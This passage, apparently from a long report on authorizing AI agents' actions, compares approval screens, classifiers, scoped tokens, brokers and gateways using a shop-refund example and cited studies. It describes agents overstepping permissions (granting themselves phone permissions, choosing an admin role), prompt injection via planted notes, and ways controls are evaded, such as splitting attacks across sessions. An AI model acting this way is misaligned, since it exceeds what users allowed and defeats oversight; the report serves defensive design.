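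Limits that are too tight interrupt the work, which puts pressure on teams to loosen them. McGuinness describes IBAC, a system that turns a user's request into permissions and checks every tool call against them. Its strict mode, which named specific recipients and resources, blocked all 240 attempted injections on AgentDojo, but agents had to stop and ask for predictable permissions. In its permissive mode, some attacks succeeded because a broad permission happened to cover them. McGuinness expects that teams who face constant interruptions will widen their approval templates until a template becomes "a broad standing grant with a respectable name". The shop's role also started out tight and grew through a series of reasonable additions.

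### Two plans for the same refund

So far the plan has been a given, and the question has been which permissions it needs. Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege should begin earlier, with the choice of plan. Consider two ways to carry out the original £40 refund:

| | Direct plan | Bulk plan |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records read | the customer on order 1182 | all 50,000 |
| Data sent to outsiders | none | the 50,000 records, emailed to an analysis service that finds the customer and drafts the message |
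| Refund | £40 on order 1182, to the original card | £40 on order 1182, to the original card |
| Email to the customer | yes | yes |

The customer gets the same money and much the same message under either plan. The bulk plan needs every permission it includes, so a solver given that plan would correctly find that the agent has to read 50,000 records. The solver would have minimized the permissions for a plan that is more intrusive than the job requires.

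Let Π(g, q) be the plans that achieve goal g with at least quality q, A(π) the permissions that plan π needs, and G the permissions already granted. Zhou and Zhang's condition is that the agent should look for a plan

π ∈ Π(g, q) such that A(π) ⊆ G,

and propose a wider grant only if it finds none. It could also offer a reduced result or ask the user to clarify the request. If several plans fit, the agent should weigh how much access and disclosure each involves, along with its cost and the effort it demands from the user.

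If G is the approved operation, only the direct plan fits. If G is the combined rights of the agent's accounts, both plans fit, because those accounts can read every record and email any address. If G is the clerk's rights, the bulk plan fails, but a smaller version that sends out the records of the clerk's 8,000 customers would pass. The condition is therefore most useful when somebody has already set a narrow grant, and it can't replace one.

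Now suppose the original card is closed. The agent could look for another plan within the grant, such as checking whether the payment service can redirect the refund to the replacement card, if the approval allows that. If there is no such plan, it should ask the clerk instead of handing the job to the finance agent.

Most of the analysed tasks in the Authorization Drift Benchmark had at least one successful run without drift, which suggests that a plan within the grant often exists. Getting an agent to search for that plan is harder. An agent that gives up after one failed attempt will report too early that no plan fits, and a manipulated agent may do so on purpose. Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that some plans are hard to rank. For example, one plan may need sensitive records inside the company while another sends less sensitive data to an outside service, and the company may have to choose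 between them by policy.

### Approving the search first

A middle course is to approve a limited search, then use its results to approve the operation. Zhou and Zhang call this staged authorization. It relies on the fact that finding out what a job requires may take less access than doing the job. For the clerk's vaguer request, the stages could be:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What it learns |
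|---|---|---|
| Search | Read order 1182, its packing list and the customer's contact details for 15 minutes | A £40 item was missing from the parcel |
| Operation | Refund £40 on order 1182 to the original card and email the customer | The card is closed |
| Wider operation, after a new approval | Send £40 to the customer's bank account | The customer has been paid |

The agent can't move money or write to anyone during the search. The clerk then approves an exact sum at the second stage, which nobody could have stated at the first stage.

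McGuinness treats the board papers example in a similar way. Version 1 of the authority lets the agent read the quarter's financial reports and forecasts and the internal board materials, but not change or publish anything. If the search turns up only expected differences, version 2 lets the agent write drafts and assemble the papers. Version 3 allows outside publication, and the system issues it only after the financial officer confirms. Each version has a new number so services can reject tokens from an earlier stage.

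The service that manages the mission makes the change from version 1 to version 2 without the financial officer's approval, on the grounds that the new permissions still serve the approved purpose. Zhou and Zhang would present any proposed expansion as a separate approval, and McGuinness's own draft standard requires a new mission for anything wider. If the service can add permissions itself, a person or a rule must judge whether each addition still serves the purpose. A rule is enough for the shop, for instance one that allows a refund of no more than the listed price of an item missing from the parcel. With a vaguer purpose, the company would need a person's or a model's judgement, and Noyan's error rates suggest that the model would often be wrong.

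McGuinness describes an agent that is preparing notes for a customer's contract renewal and finds that it needs the billing history, which is in another organisation's system. No simple rule would settle whether the agent should get access. Broad approval at the start would have let it take this step without the user noticing the change, but it would lose most of its independence if it had to ask at every new resource. McGuinness thinks the most plausible answer is a policy that sets out which expansions of access need a person's approval, but says the technical standards for this are still incomplete.

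Users could be interrupted often. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of a person using an agent with Gmail. Between 18% and 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related calls into one request and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. McGuinness would also approve predictable expansions in advance. The shop could decide once that a refund may go to the customer's verified bank account when the original card is closed, provided the amount stays the same. He wants someone to review such exceptions regularly and retire templates that have grown beyond their original task.

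Searching first also exposes the agent to other people's text before anyone has set the final limits. A planted note could lead it to propose the wrong bank account for the second stage, and the protection would then depend on someone rejecting the proposal, as with Progent's approval of wider policies. The agent also keeps what it has read after the search stage ends. If the search had included the staff notes, the accounting password would still be in the agent's context when it gained permission to send email, so the table above leaves the notes out.

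Granting permissions in stages works less well when the agent has to act to gather information. If an agent researching vendors has to ask a supplier for a price, the company can't allow that research while forbidding contact with outsiders. It could let the agent send only a fixed enquiry containing no private data, and have a person approve any other message.

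## Whether human approval is a sound source of authority

If authority comes from the approved operation, everything the refund workflow may do depends on the clerk pressing "approve", so the authority is only as good as the clerk's review. Many products already rely on such reviews. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems had a step for some form of approval during a run.

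Human approval can fail because the approver doesn't read the request, or because the screen doesn't match what will run. The approver may also have no right to approve the request, or the agent may have given the approval itself. The evidence on the first two problems is much better than on the last two.

### How closely people read

The largest measurements come from companies that sell coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission prompts. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

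Most prompts concern routine commands, and a careful reader would accept nearly all of them too, so these rates don't show that users are careless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI had a separate model review similar requests from its own coding agent. The model approved 713 out of 720, or 99%.

A better test includes a request that a careful reader would reject. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

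Anthropic used this study to justify replacing the prompts with its own software. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Each saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, not from following the same person as they got tired. But even if the true catch rate were three times as high, people would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

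People seem to do better when bad requests are common. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw only a short description rejected 45% of the bad requests. A clerk who gets one bad refund request a month is closer to the position of Anthropic's testers.

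Many users admit that they don't read approval prompts carefully. In a small study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Some users turn the prompts off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom.

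### What the screen displays

Reading an approval prompt carefully doesn't help if the prompt leaves out what the call will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files (some reports had both problems). For example, a prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a raw command on a single line as the usual form of approval prompt in production systems.

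Sometimes even the full command doesn't show a reviewer what is wrong. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted and the recipient is approved, so a reviewer can find the problem only by learning how the agent made the file.

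The study gave different groups of 20 people four versions of the approval screen:

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
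| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Showing reviewers more information considerably reduced bad approvals. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, stating it lowered the rate of bad approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with showing the full log, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about one in four bad requests.

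How reliable an approval is also depends on who writes the text on the screen. If the agent describes its own pending call, it can leave out an inconvenient detail, such as a hidden extra recipient on an email. Kodathala and colleagues compared such descriptions with a screen that separate software built from the actual call. With 15 language models as approvers, the software-built screen raised the share of attacks caught from 30% to 98%, although the models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks. The test shows that the agent's descriptions hid necessary information, but it included no people, so it doesn't show how often a person would notice that information on a better screen.

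### What a hash of the approval proves

Some of the designs described earlier, including McGuinness's missions, keep a hash that reveals any later change to the stored approval. The hash doesn't show whether the person approving saw the stored text. If that text said £400 from the start, but the clerk's screen said only "Refund the customer on order 1182", the hash would still match.

A signature from the clerk's passkey adds evidence that the clerk's device took part, but it has the same limitation, because the passkey signs the data it receives without displaying it. Kodathala and colleagues therefore limit their claim that the user saw the request to cases where the software displayed it accurately.

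| Claim about the refund approval | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The stored request hasn't changed | The hash matches |
| The clerk's device approved that request | The signature is valid |
| The screen displayed £40, order 1182 and the original card | Trusted software built the screen from the stored request |
| The clerk read and understood the screen | Nothing in the stored record |

European rules for remote payments require that the payer see the amount and the payee, and the approval code becomes invalid if either changes. The shop could copy this rule for refunds by showing the clerk the amount and the destination card. Even then, the record couldn't prove that the clerk had looked at them.

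### The approver's rights and knowledge

A clerk who reads everything can still approve something they have no authority to approve, such as the £2,000 refund. If the agent in the gym case had asked Andrew before cancelling a stranger's booking, his "yes" wouldn't have authorised the cancellation, because the booking wasn't his.

Software can look up whether someone has this kind of right, so the check needn't depend on anyone's attention. But it has to cover the person affected as well as the person asking. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the running job with the most similar name, which might belong to a colleague. The user has the right to cancel their own job, but approving the agent's choice wouldn't give them the right to cancel the colleague's.

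An approver may also have the right to approve a command without knowing enough to judge it. Trębacz and colleagues list lack of expertise, along with fatigue, among the reasons users approve commands they don't fully understand. Anthropic describes an employee who asked an agent for read-only access to billing. The agent chose a role with full administrative control of the company's cloud account, and Anthropic's automatic check stopped it. A manager asked to approve that role by name would have needed to know what it included.

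There is little evidence on how much expertise helps. Anthropic used professional testers, Hossain and colleagues used volunteers from social media, and another study recruited only people outside the software industry. None of these studies compared experts with novices on the same requests.

In the other study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. Among those who had to approve every action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 35% allowed the assistant to read recent bank transactions. Yan counts both as failures to block overreach. But people are entitled to let an assistant read their own bank records, and well-informed approval of an unrequested action can legitimately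 extend the task. Participants may have wanted some of the actions they allowed.

### An agent that approves its own request

An approval adds nothing if the agent can supply it. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) studies agents that operate a phone through its screen and answer permission pop-ups themselves. The pop-up is supposed to give the phone's owner a choice, but here the model carrying out the task also grants the permissions. Telling the agents to consider whether the task needed each permission reduced unnecessary grants in the more permissive models. Stricter instructions nearly eliminated unnecessary grants, but the agents also refused many permissions they needed.

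Similar doubts arise about code written by agents. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* counted 230 agent-written changes that established software projects accepted in May and early June 2026. GitHub listed no human reviewer for 44.3% of them. The rate of human review ranged from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor, another coding agent. When no reviewer is listed, the record doesn't show who read the code, if anyone. The programmer who ran the agent may have read it before submitting it, so a missing reviewer doesn't prove that the agent approved its own work.

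Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval protects an action only if someone who takes over the agent can't also produce the approval. A passkey on the clerk's own phone can meet this condition, but a "yes" in a chat that the agent can write to doesn't. They audited ten software systems for running agents and, by their reading, none produced an approval record that an outsider could verify. A company using one of these systems could therefore have trouble proving that a person approved a disputed refund.

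### One approval for a whole plan

If people don't read dozens of small prompts, a company could ask them to approve fewer, larger units of work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its requests for single permissions. People evidently give plans more thought. But they may often reject a plan because it is a poor solution, not because it is dangerous, and Anthropic didn't plant dangerous steps in plans to see whether users noticed.

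Engineers already work this way with Terraform, a program that sets up and changes servers, databases and networks:

1. An engineer edits a file that describes the systems the company wants.
2. Terraform compares the description with what exists and lists everything it would create, change or destroy.
3. It saves this list as a plan file, which a colleague can review.
4. The engineer gives the saved plan back to Terraform, which carries out the listed actions without asking again.

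The colleague approves the effects of the change as well as the command that starts it, and the same file is used for the review and the execution. The plan marks some values as unknown, such as a new server's address, which the cloud provider assigns only when it creates the server. The method also depends on an ordinary program being able to work out the whole change beforehand, as it could for the £40 refund but not for the clerk's vaguer request.

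The main objection to approving a plan is that a dangerous step can hide among harmless ones. This is a familiar problem in Terraform, where changing one setting can force the program to destroy a database and build a new one. The plan lists this step, but a tired reviewer can miss it among a hundred others. Hossain and colleagues found a related weakness in their best screen. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 bad requests whether they saw the stated consequence or the full log. These groups are small, but a one-sentence summary may well be too short for a long chain.

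Separate prompts can also become too numerous to review carefully. If the clerk has to approve 60 refunds in an afternoon, each with three calls, they will face 180 prompts. Spending 38.6 seconds on each, the median time with a full log in Hossain and colleagues' study, would take almost two hours. The clerk is much more likely to start clicking through them, and Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands at that stage.

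The evidence therefore favours larger units, provided that the dangerous steps stand out. The shop could present the 60 refunds as one list, but put any refund over £100 at the top and require a separate approval for it. The £400 refund on order 1183 would then be hard to miss. Terraform goes further by letting engineers mark a database as protected. It then rejects any plan that would destroy the database, even if nobody reads the plan.

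### Rules that allow, ask or refuse

Users can also decide in advance which actions the agent may always take, which it must ask about first and which it may never take. Yan compared three groups. The first had to approve each action, the second had a model allow some actions and refer the rest to them, and the third wrote such rules in advance for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

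| | Approve every action | Model refers some actions | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the system asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The rules group blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After adjustment, the gap between it and the group approving every action was 20.1 percentage points. That gap remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the gap between the rules group and the model-assisted group did not. Yan added participants to the rules group partway through, but the result was similar without them.

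Most participants had used the rules to postpone the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 at the time. "Never" would have blocked every private-data action without stopping anything the task required, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category. That choice was reasonable because they didn't know which actions would come up that day, but it gave them little protection.

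People might find it easier to commit to more specific rules. ConLeash, the system in *Options, Not Clicks*, let people set limits such as sending email only to addresses at one company. The 16 participants granted limited, reusable permissions 3.5 times as often with ConLeash as with ordinary prompts.

When users write their own rules, many make them far too broad. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. A common kind allows any Python program to run, which in practice allows any code. Trębacz and colleagues found the same kind of rule among a sizable minority of OpenAI staff.

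A good rule for the shop might allow refunds of up to £50 to the original card, require the clerk's approval for larger ones and block refunds to any other card. This would save the clerk a lot of clicking, but it would also allow a £40 refund on order 1183 that nobody had requested, just as the tight role did. An "allow" rule is a standing permission, even though a user granted it rather than an administrator.

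### Software that approves routine calls

Coding agents increasingly leave approval decisions to software. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that by 12 November 2026, automatic approval was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan. In this mode, a classifier model allows or blocks any tool call that simpler rules haven't already allowed. It receives the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

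OpenAI's version starts with a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can work freely. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person. The reviewing model rejected seven of those. The agent then found a safer method in four cases and stopped to ask in three.

Both companies measured how well their software catches an agent that oversteps its task, using their own data:

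- OpenAI's reviewer rejected 90.3% of synthetic cases.
- Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with 1,053 people.
- In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases, its classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls.

On these figures, the software does much better than a person clicking through prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that it may do worse than someone who reviews each call carefully, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled their reviewer into approving commands it should have rejected, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee of security.

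Referring the right actions to a person isn't enough either. In Yan's study, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to participants and skipped eight other prompts. Participants still approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, a slightly higher share than people who had to answer every prompt. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so skipping some might matter more over a full working day.

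Automatic approval also raises the question of where a call's authority comes from if no person approved it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant." On this view, the reviewer only decides whether a call fits what the user and the company have already allowed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. For the £40 refund, an ordinary program could compare the call with the approval. But if the clerk had written only "Refund what they're owed", the classifier would have to guess how much the clerk had agreed to.

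## Whether the approved limits survive execution

Even if a clerk approves the right refund, the payment service can carry out a different one. The service receives a credential and a call, not the approval. Software has to turn "£40 on order 1182 to the original card" into something the service can check, and it may lose some of the limits.

Zhou and Zhang show this with an example about email. A user allows an agent to send one summary to one person, Alice. The system records both limits correctly, but then issues a credential that grants general permission to send mail. If the agent writes to Bob instead, the mail service finds that the credential is genuine and covers sending mail, so it delivers the message. A stricter check of the credential wouldn't help, because the credential doesn't mention Alice.

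Limits that exist only as text in the agent's context are even easier to lose. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which software condensed an agent's earlier turns and kept an average of only 17% of the user's constraints. They also cite a study of agent instruction files in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software around the model. If the shop writes "never refund a different card" in such a file, the rule may depend entirely on the model following it.

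### A condition for preserving the policy

Let P be the approved policy and M(P) the credentials and checks that implement it. E(M(P)) is then the set of effects that this implementation allows. These effects are concrete, such as a payment to a particular card number, while the policy uses terms like "the original card". A mapping α translates the effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy allows. Zhou and Zhang's condition is

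α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

In words, every effect that the implementation allows must be one that the policy allows. For the refund, ⟦P⟧ is the approved operation, A. If the agent's accounts are the only control, the implementation allows everything in R, the agent's combined rights. The condition fails because R includes a £41 refund on order 1182. It fails even if the agent never attempts that refund, so you can't confirm from a clean log that the limits are intact.

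The condition restricts which calls an implementation can make but doesn't require it to make any, so an implementation that refuses every call satisfies it but gets no work done. The condition also takes the policy P as given, so it can't show whether P matches what the clerk meant.

A program can check the condition automatically if three requirements hold:

- The policy and the descriptions of the tools' effects use a language simple enough for a program to settle every such comparison.
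- The mapping α includes too much rather than too little when it is unsure. If a call might read one record or all of them, it counts as reading all of them.
- The agent has no unmonitored way to act.

An agent with three narrow tools could plausibly meet these requirements, but one that can run any command would have much more trouble with the last two.

Some limits apply to several calls together. The policy allows one £40 refund but not two, even though the second call is identical to the first. For such limits, both sides of the condition must contain whole histories of calls instead of single effects.

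### What services check today

According to Zhou and Zhang, the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules standardize how the two ends of a connection identify themselves and which coarse scopes a token carries. A scope such as "refunds:create" can't carry the approved limits, so a server needs its own copy of them to check a call's arguments against them.

The call often has to cross a second boundary, between the tool server and the payment service behind it. The agent's token works only at the tool server, so the server needs another credential for the payment service, often one belonging to a service account.

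| Where | What it contains about the refund |
|---|---|
| The approval | £40 on order 1182, to the original card |
| The agent's token for the tool server | refunds:create |
| The tool server's account at the payment service | any order, up to £5,000 |

If the agent asks to refund £400 on order 1183, the call passes both checks. Token exchange could give the payment service the clerk's identity, but the service still wouldn't have the £40 limit.

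A broker, such as the one Yu and colleagues designed, avoids this problem by comparing the call with the approval before using the credential. The payment service can then keep accepting a broad credential, as long as only the broker can use it. But the broker has to work out what each call will affect, which can be difficult.

### From a call to the resources it needs

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) defines permissions over resources instead of tools. An application arranges its resources in a tree. In a calendar, for example, years contain months, which contain days. A permission combines a place in the tree with an action, such as reading June 2026.

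When the agent makes a call, a "permission function" written for that application takes the call's name and arguments and returns the permissions the call needs. AC4A allows the call only if the permissions the user has granted cover all of them. For a call to refund order 1182, the function could return "refund" on "order 1182". The same call with order 1183 would need a permission that nobody had granted.

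Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a flight booking that involved Outlook, Expedia and a payment wallet. With permission to read the June 2026 calendar, the agent could look for free days, but AC4A blocked it from reading July or adding an event in June. AC4A also blocked the booking until the user granted permission to book that particular flight, and then blocked access to the credit card. The same permissions worked when the agent used the websites directly, because AC4A hid the parts of each page the agent wasn't permitted to use. The researchers triggered the forbidden requests by hand and report no attack success rates, so the demonstration shows that the approach can work with real services, but not how reliably.

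AC4A relies on the permission function being correct. If a calendar call reads events from January to mid-February but the function returns only January, AC4A would allow the call with permission for January alone. This is the dangerous kind of error in α, because the mapping omits part of what the call does. Sharma and Grossman consider the need to write and maintain these mappings the system's most significant practical limitation.

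AC4A also can't yet compare amounts, so a refund limit such as "under $200" would need its own place in the resource tree. Its permissions last until someone removes them, so permission to refund order 1182 would allow a second refund.

### From a click to a web request

An agent that uses the shop's website through a browser may have no refund tool, only the ability to click and type. The same click can issue a refund on one page and open a help article on another. An agent can also easily get around a block on particular browser actions. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *ceLLMate* that an agent that couldn't navigate directly to a website could search for it and click on the result.

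Their system therefore checks the requests the browser sends to websites. The website's developer publishes an "agent sitemap", which lists these requests and names the action each one performs, such as "PlaceOrder". Policies forbid the named actions, allow them, or allow them under a condition. A language model selects policies based on the user's request, and the user confirms them.

The models that Meng and colleagues tested selected the right policies for at least 94% of tasks in each category. They did less well on the 32 shopping tasks that also required values such as a maximum price, getting both the policies and the values right in 81% to 97% of cases.

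A price limit on each checkout doesn't limit total spending. If a policy allows checkouts under $50, an agent can check out two carts at $49 each and spend $98. Meng and colleagues can add a counter so that the policy allows only one checkout under $50. The total also sometimes appears only on the page, not in the request. If the agent changes a quantity and checks out before the page updates, the system might check the old total. Meng and colleagues reduce this risk by slowing down the agent's actions.

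The system was tested on GitLab with policies that allowed only reading and writing issues. Twelve scripts imitated an agent under an attacker's full control and tried attacks such as stealing access tokens or deleting projects. The system blocked all 12, and navigation took 7% to 15% longer with it. But every attack needed an action that the policies forbade. The system doesn't check the content of permitted actions, so it wouldn't stop an agent from putting secrets it had already read into a permitted comment. If the sitemap is incomplete or wrong, the agent may have as much access as it would without the system.

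### From a name to the actual object

A call can also have exactly the approved arguments and still affect the wrong thing. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes this flaw in six coding assistants. A file in the project folder was a link to a file in the user's home directory. The approval screen showed the link's name, so the user approved a change to one file and the assistant changed another.

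"That customer" and "the original card" are names in the same sense. If someone changes the email address on the customer's record after the clerk approves the refund, the email still matches the wording of the approval but goes to a different address.

Commey's system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), runs a coding agent in a sandbox where it can act only by sending requests to a broker. The broker handles each request in six steps:

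1. It checks who sent the request.
2. It finds the actual object that the request would affect.
3. It decides whether the policy allows that operation on that object.
4. If the policy requires approval, it holds the request for a person.
5. It carries out the operation, checking that it has reached the object it authorized.
6. It records the outcome.

When reading a file, for example, the broker records the operating system's identifier for the file in step 2 and stops in step 5 if it reaches a file with a different identifier. An approval covers one request on one object and works only once. The shop could do the same by storing the customer's actual address and a card identifier in the approval, then checking that both still match just before the agent acts.

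Commey tested ZTAC and two simpler setups against 74 attacks, including replays of 10 publicly disclosed incidents.

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 66 |
| List of permitted tools and a sandbox for commands | 56 |
| ZTAC | 2 |

ZTAC also held 14 attacks for a person to review, so its full protection depends on reviewers rejecting them. The two attacks that succeeded hid a secret in traffic to a permitted destination. ZTAC completed 43 of 46 harmless operations but only 4 of 7 longer workflows, which is a considerable drawback.

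Commey built both the system and the set of attacks, so an independent test could give worse results. While building and reviewing ZTAC, Commey found eight flaws in it, seven of which came from confusing a name with an object. This mistake is evidently easy to make, even for someone looking for it. ZTAC also has the advantage of being able to inspect files on the same computer, while the shop's broker would have to rely on whatever identifiers the payment service provides.

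### Tokens that holders can only narrow

Limits can also be lost when an agent delegates work. Nobody can change an ordinary signed token after the authorization server issues it, so an agent that passes it on passes on all its permissions. In an example from *CAPMAS*, agents that need access only to projects also get access to personnel data. An agent could exchange the token for a narrower one, but that requires contacting the server. An attenuating token lets its holder add restrictions without contacting the server, and later holders can't remove them.

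Macaroons are one kind of attenuating token. The issuer has a secret key k and signs the token's identifier t. Each new restriction rᵢ gets a signature that uses the previous signature as its key:

s₀ = HMAC(k, t), sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, rᵢ).

HMAC is a function that turns a key and a message into a short code without revealing the key. The token contains t, the restrictions and only the latest signature. A holder can use that signature to add a restriction but can't work backwards from it to remove one. A service that has the key k recalculates the chain of signatures and then checks every restriction.

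Suppose the shop's coordinating agent holds a token for refunds of up to £5,000. It adds the limit "order 1182 only" before passing the token to the refund agent, which adds "at most £40" before passing it to the finance agent. The finance agent can't use this token to refund £400, although it might be able to do so through its own account.

*Vouchsafe* (2026) notes that a service may need a shared secret or an online check to verify a Macaroon. Biscuit tokens use public-key signatures, so a service can verify them locally without the issuer's secret. *AIP* (2026) proposes an identity system built on Biscuit and argues that Biscuit gets more right than any other existing option. But it notes that Biscuit doesn't cover identity, so two organisations that adopt it separately may not be able to use each other's tokens. It also criticises the UCAN format, which nests each token inside the next,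 because the token's size grows with the square of the number of hand-offs.

### Two agents that may each buy one item

Attenuation limits what each agent may do but not what several agents may do together. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that has permission to buy one item and passes the job to two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items.

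Let L be the limit for the whole task and l₁, l₂, …, lₙ the limits of n sub-agents. Attenuation guarantees that

lᵢ ≤ L for every i,

but the total can still reach nL. If the shop gave two agents a £40 token each for order 1182, the customer could receive £80.

The shop could divide the limit into shares that total no more than L. Two agents could then refund £20 each. But a single item can't be divided, and one agent might run out while another still had some of its share left.

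Zhou and Zhang instead recommend a shared record in which agents reserve part of the limit before they act. Before an operation of size x, the system checks that

spent + reserved + x ≤ L,

and then adds x to the reserved amount. The check and the addition have to happen as one indivisible step. Otherwise two agents could both find the last item available before either reserved it. This means that every agent has to consult the shared record, so the shop gives up some of the convenience of tokens that agents can narrow by themselves.

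### Session history and budgets

Muruaga's *Bounded Agents*, published in August 2026, keeps this kind of record outside the model. Every tool call goes through a gateway that holds the session's signed permissions, the types of action the agents have already taken and the remaining budget. If anything needed for the decision is missing, the gateway refuses the call.

The permissions at each point in a chain of agents have four parts: resources O, action types T, classes of data D and forbidden combinations of actions X. When an agent with permissions 1 hands work to an agent whose role has permissions 2, the second agent gets

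(O₁ ∩ O₂, T₁ ∩ T₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The intersections can only shrink permissions, and the union can only add prohibitions. The budget caps the length of the chain, potential damage, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations across domains and computing cost.

Muruaga proves that an agent's blast radius, meaning the resources it can reach within its remaining damage budget, is never larger than that of the agent above it. The proof requires each agent to start with the amount of budget already used by the agent above it, instead of zero. It compares agents along a single chain, so it doesn't by itself limit the total for two agents working side by side. The gateway would need one counter for both agents to limit that total.

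A further proof covers combinations of permitted calls. Suppose each forbidden outcome requires at least one particular pair of action types, and X includes such a pair for each of these outcomes. Then no series of permitted calls can produce a forbidden outcome, because the gateway refuses whichever action would complete the pair. This guarantee requires X to be complete and stay fixed during the session, and the gateway to decide on calls from parallel agents one at a time.

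The refund is hard to constrain with this approach. It requires both reading confidential data and sending a message outside the company, so an obvious rule against doing both in the same session would block it. Muruaga lets the declared task lift such a ban if the task explicitly authorizes the pair. The agent could then put the accounting password from the customer's notes in the email, because the gateway doesn't check the message's content. The budget for irreversible effects is also too coarse. If the refund and the email both count as irreversible, the budget has to be two, which would also allow two refunds and no email.

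Muruaga tested the gateway on existing collections of attacks. In the AgentDojo test, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call directly into the agent's run, so the results don't depend on whether the model resists manipulation.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded without the gateway | With the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo, sending data out | 75–100% | 0% |
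| AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, unwanted changes | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The system does very well against data theft, which takes a combination of calls. It does much worse when a single permitted call causes the harm, a problem Muruaga leaves to other controls. The system also depends heavily on having a complete set of forbidden pairs. When Muruaga removed one pair in the InjecAgent test, the success rate for stealing data rose from 0% to 39.9%.

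Splitting an attack across two sessions also defeats the gateway, because its history covers only one session. In another AgentDojo test, agents completed 8.6 percentage points fewer tasks when a simulated person could approve the calls that required it, and 13.9 points fewer when the gateway refused those calls. Muruaga, an independent researcher, used synthetic tasks in all the tests, so there is no evidence yet from a working business.

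### One refund after a lost reply

A shared limit can also fail when a single agent tries the same operation twice. Under Vuppala's rule for access requests, an identical retry should return the first result, so a service needs a way to recognize the retry. In the next example, the broker gives the approved refund an identifier, K7, and uses it for every attempt.

| Time | Event | Customer has received |
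|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The broker creates K7 and reserves £40 | £0 |
| 12:00:01 | The broker sends the refund with K7 | £0 |
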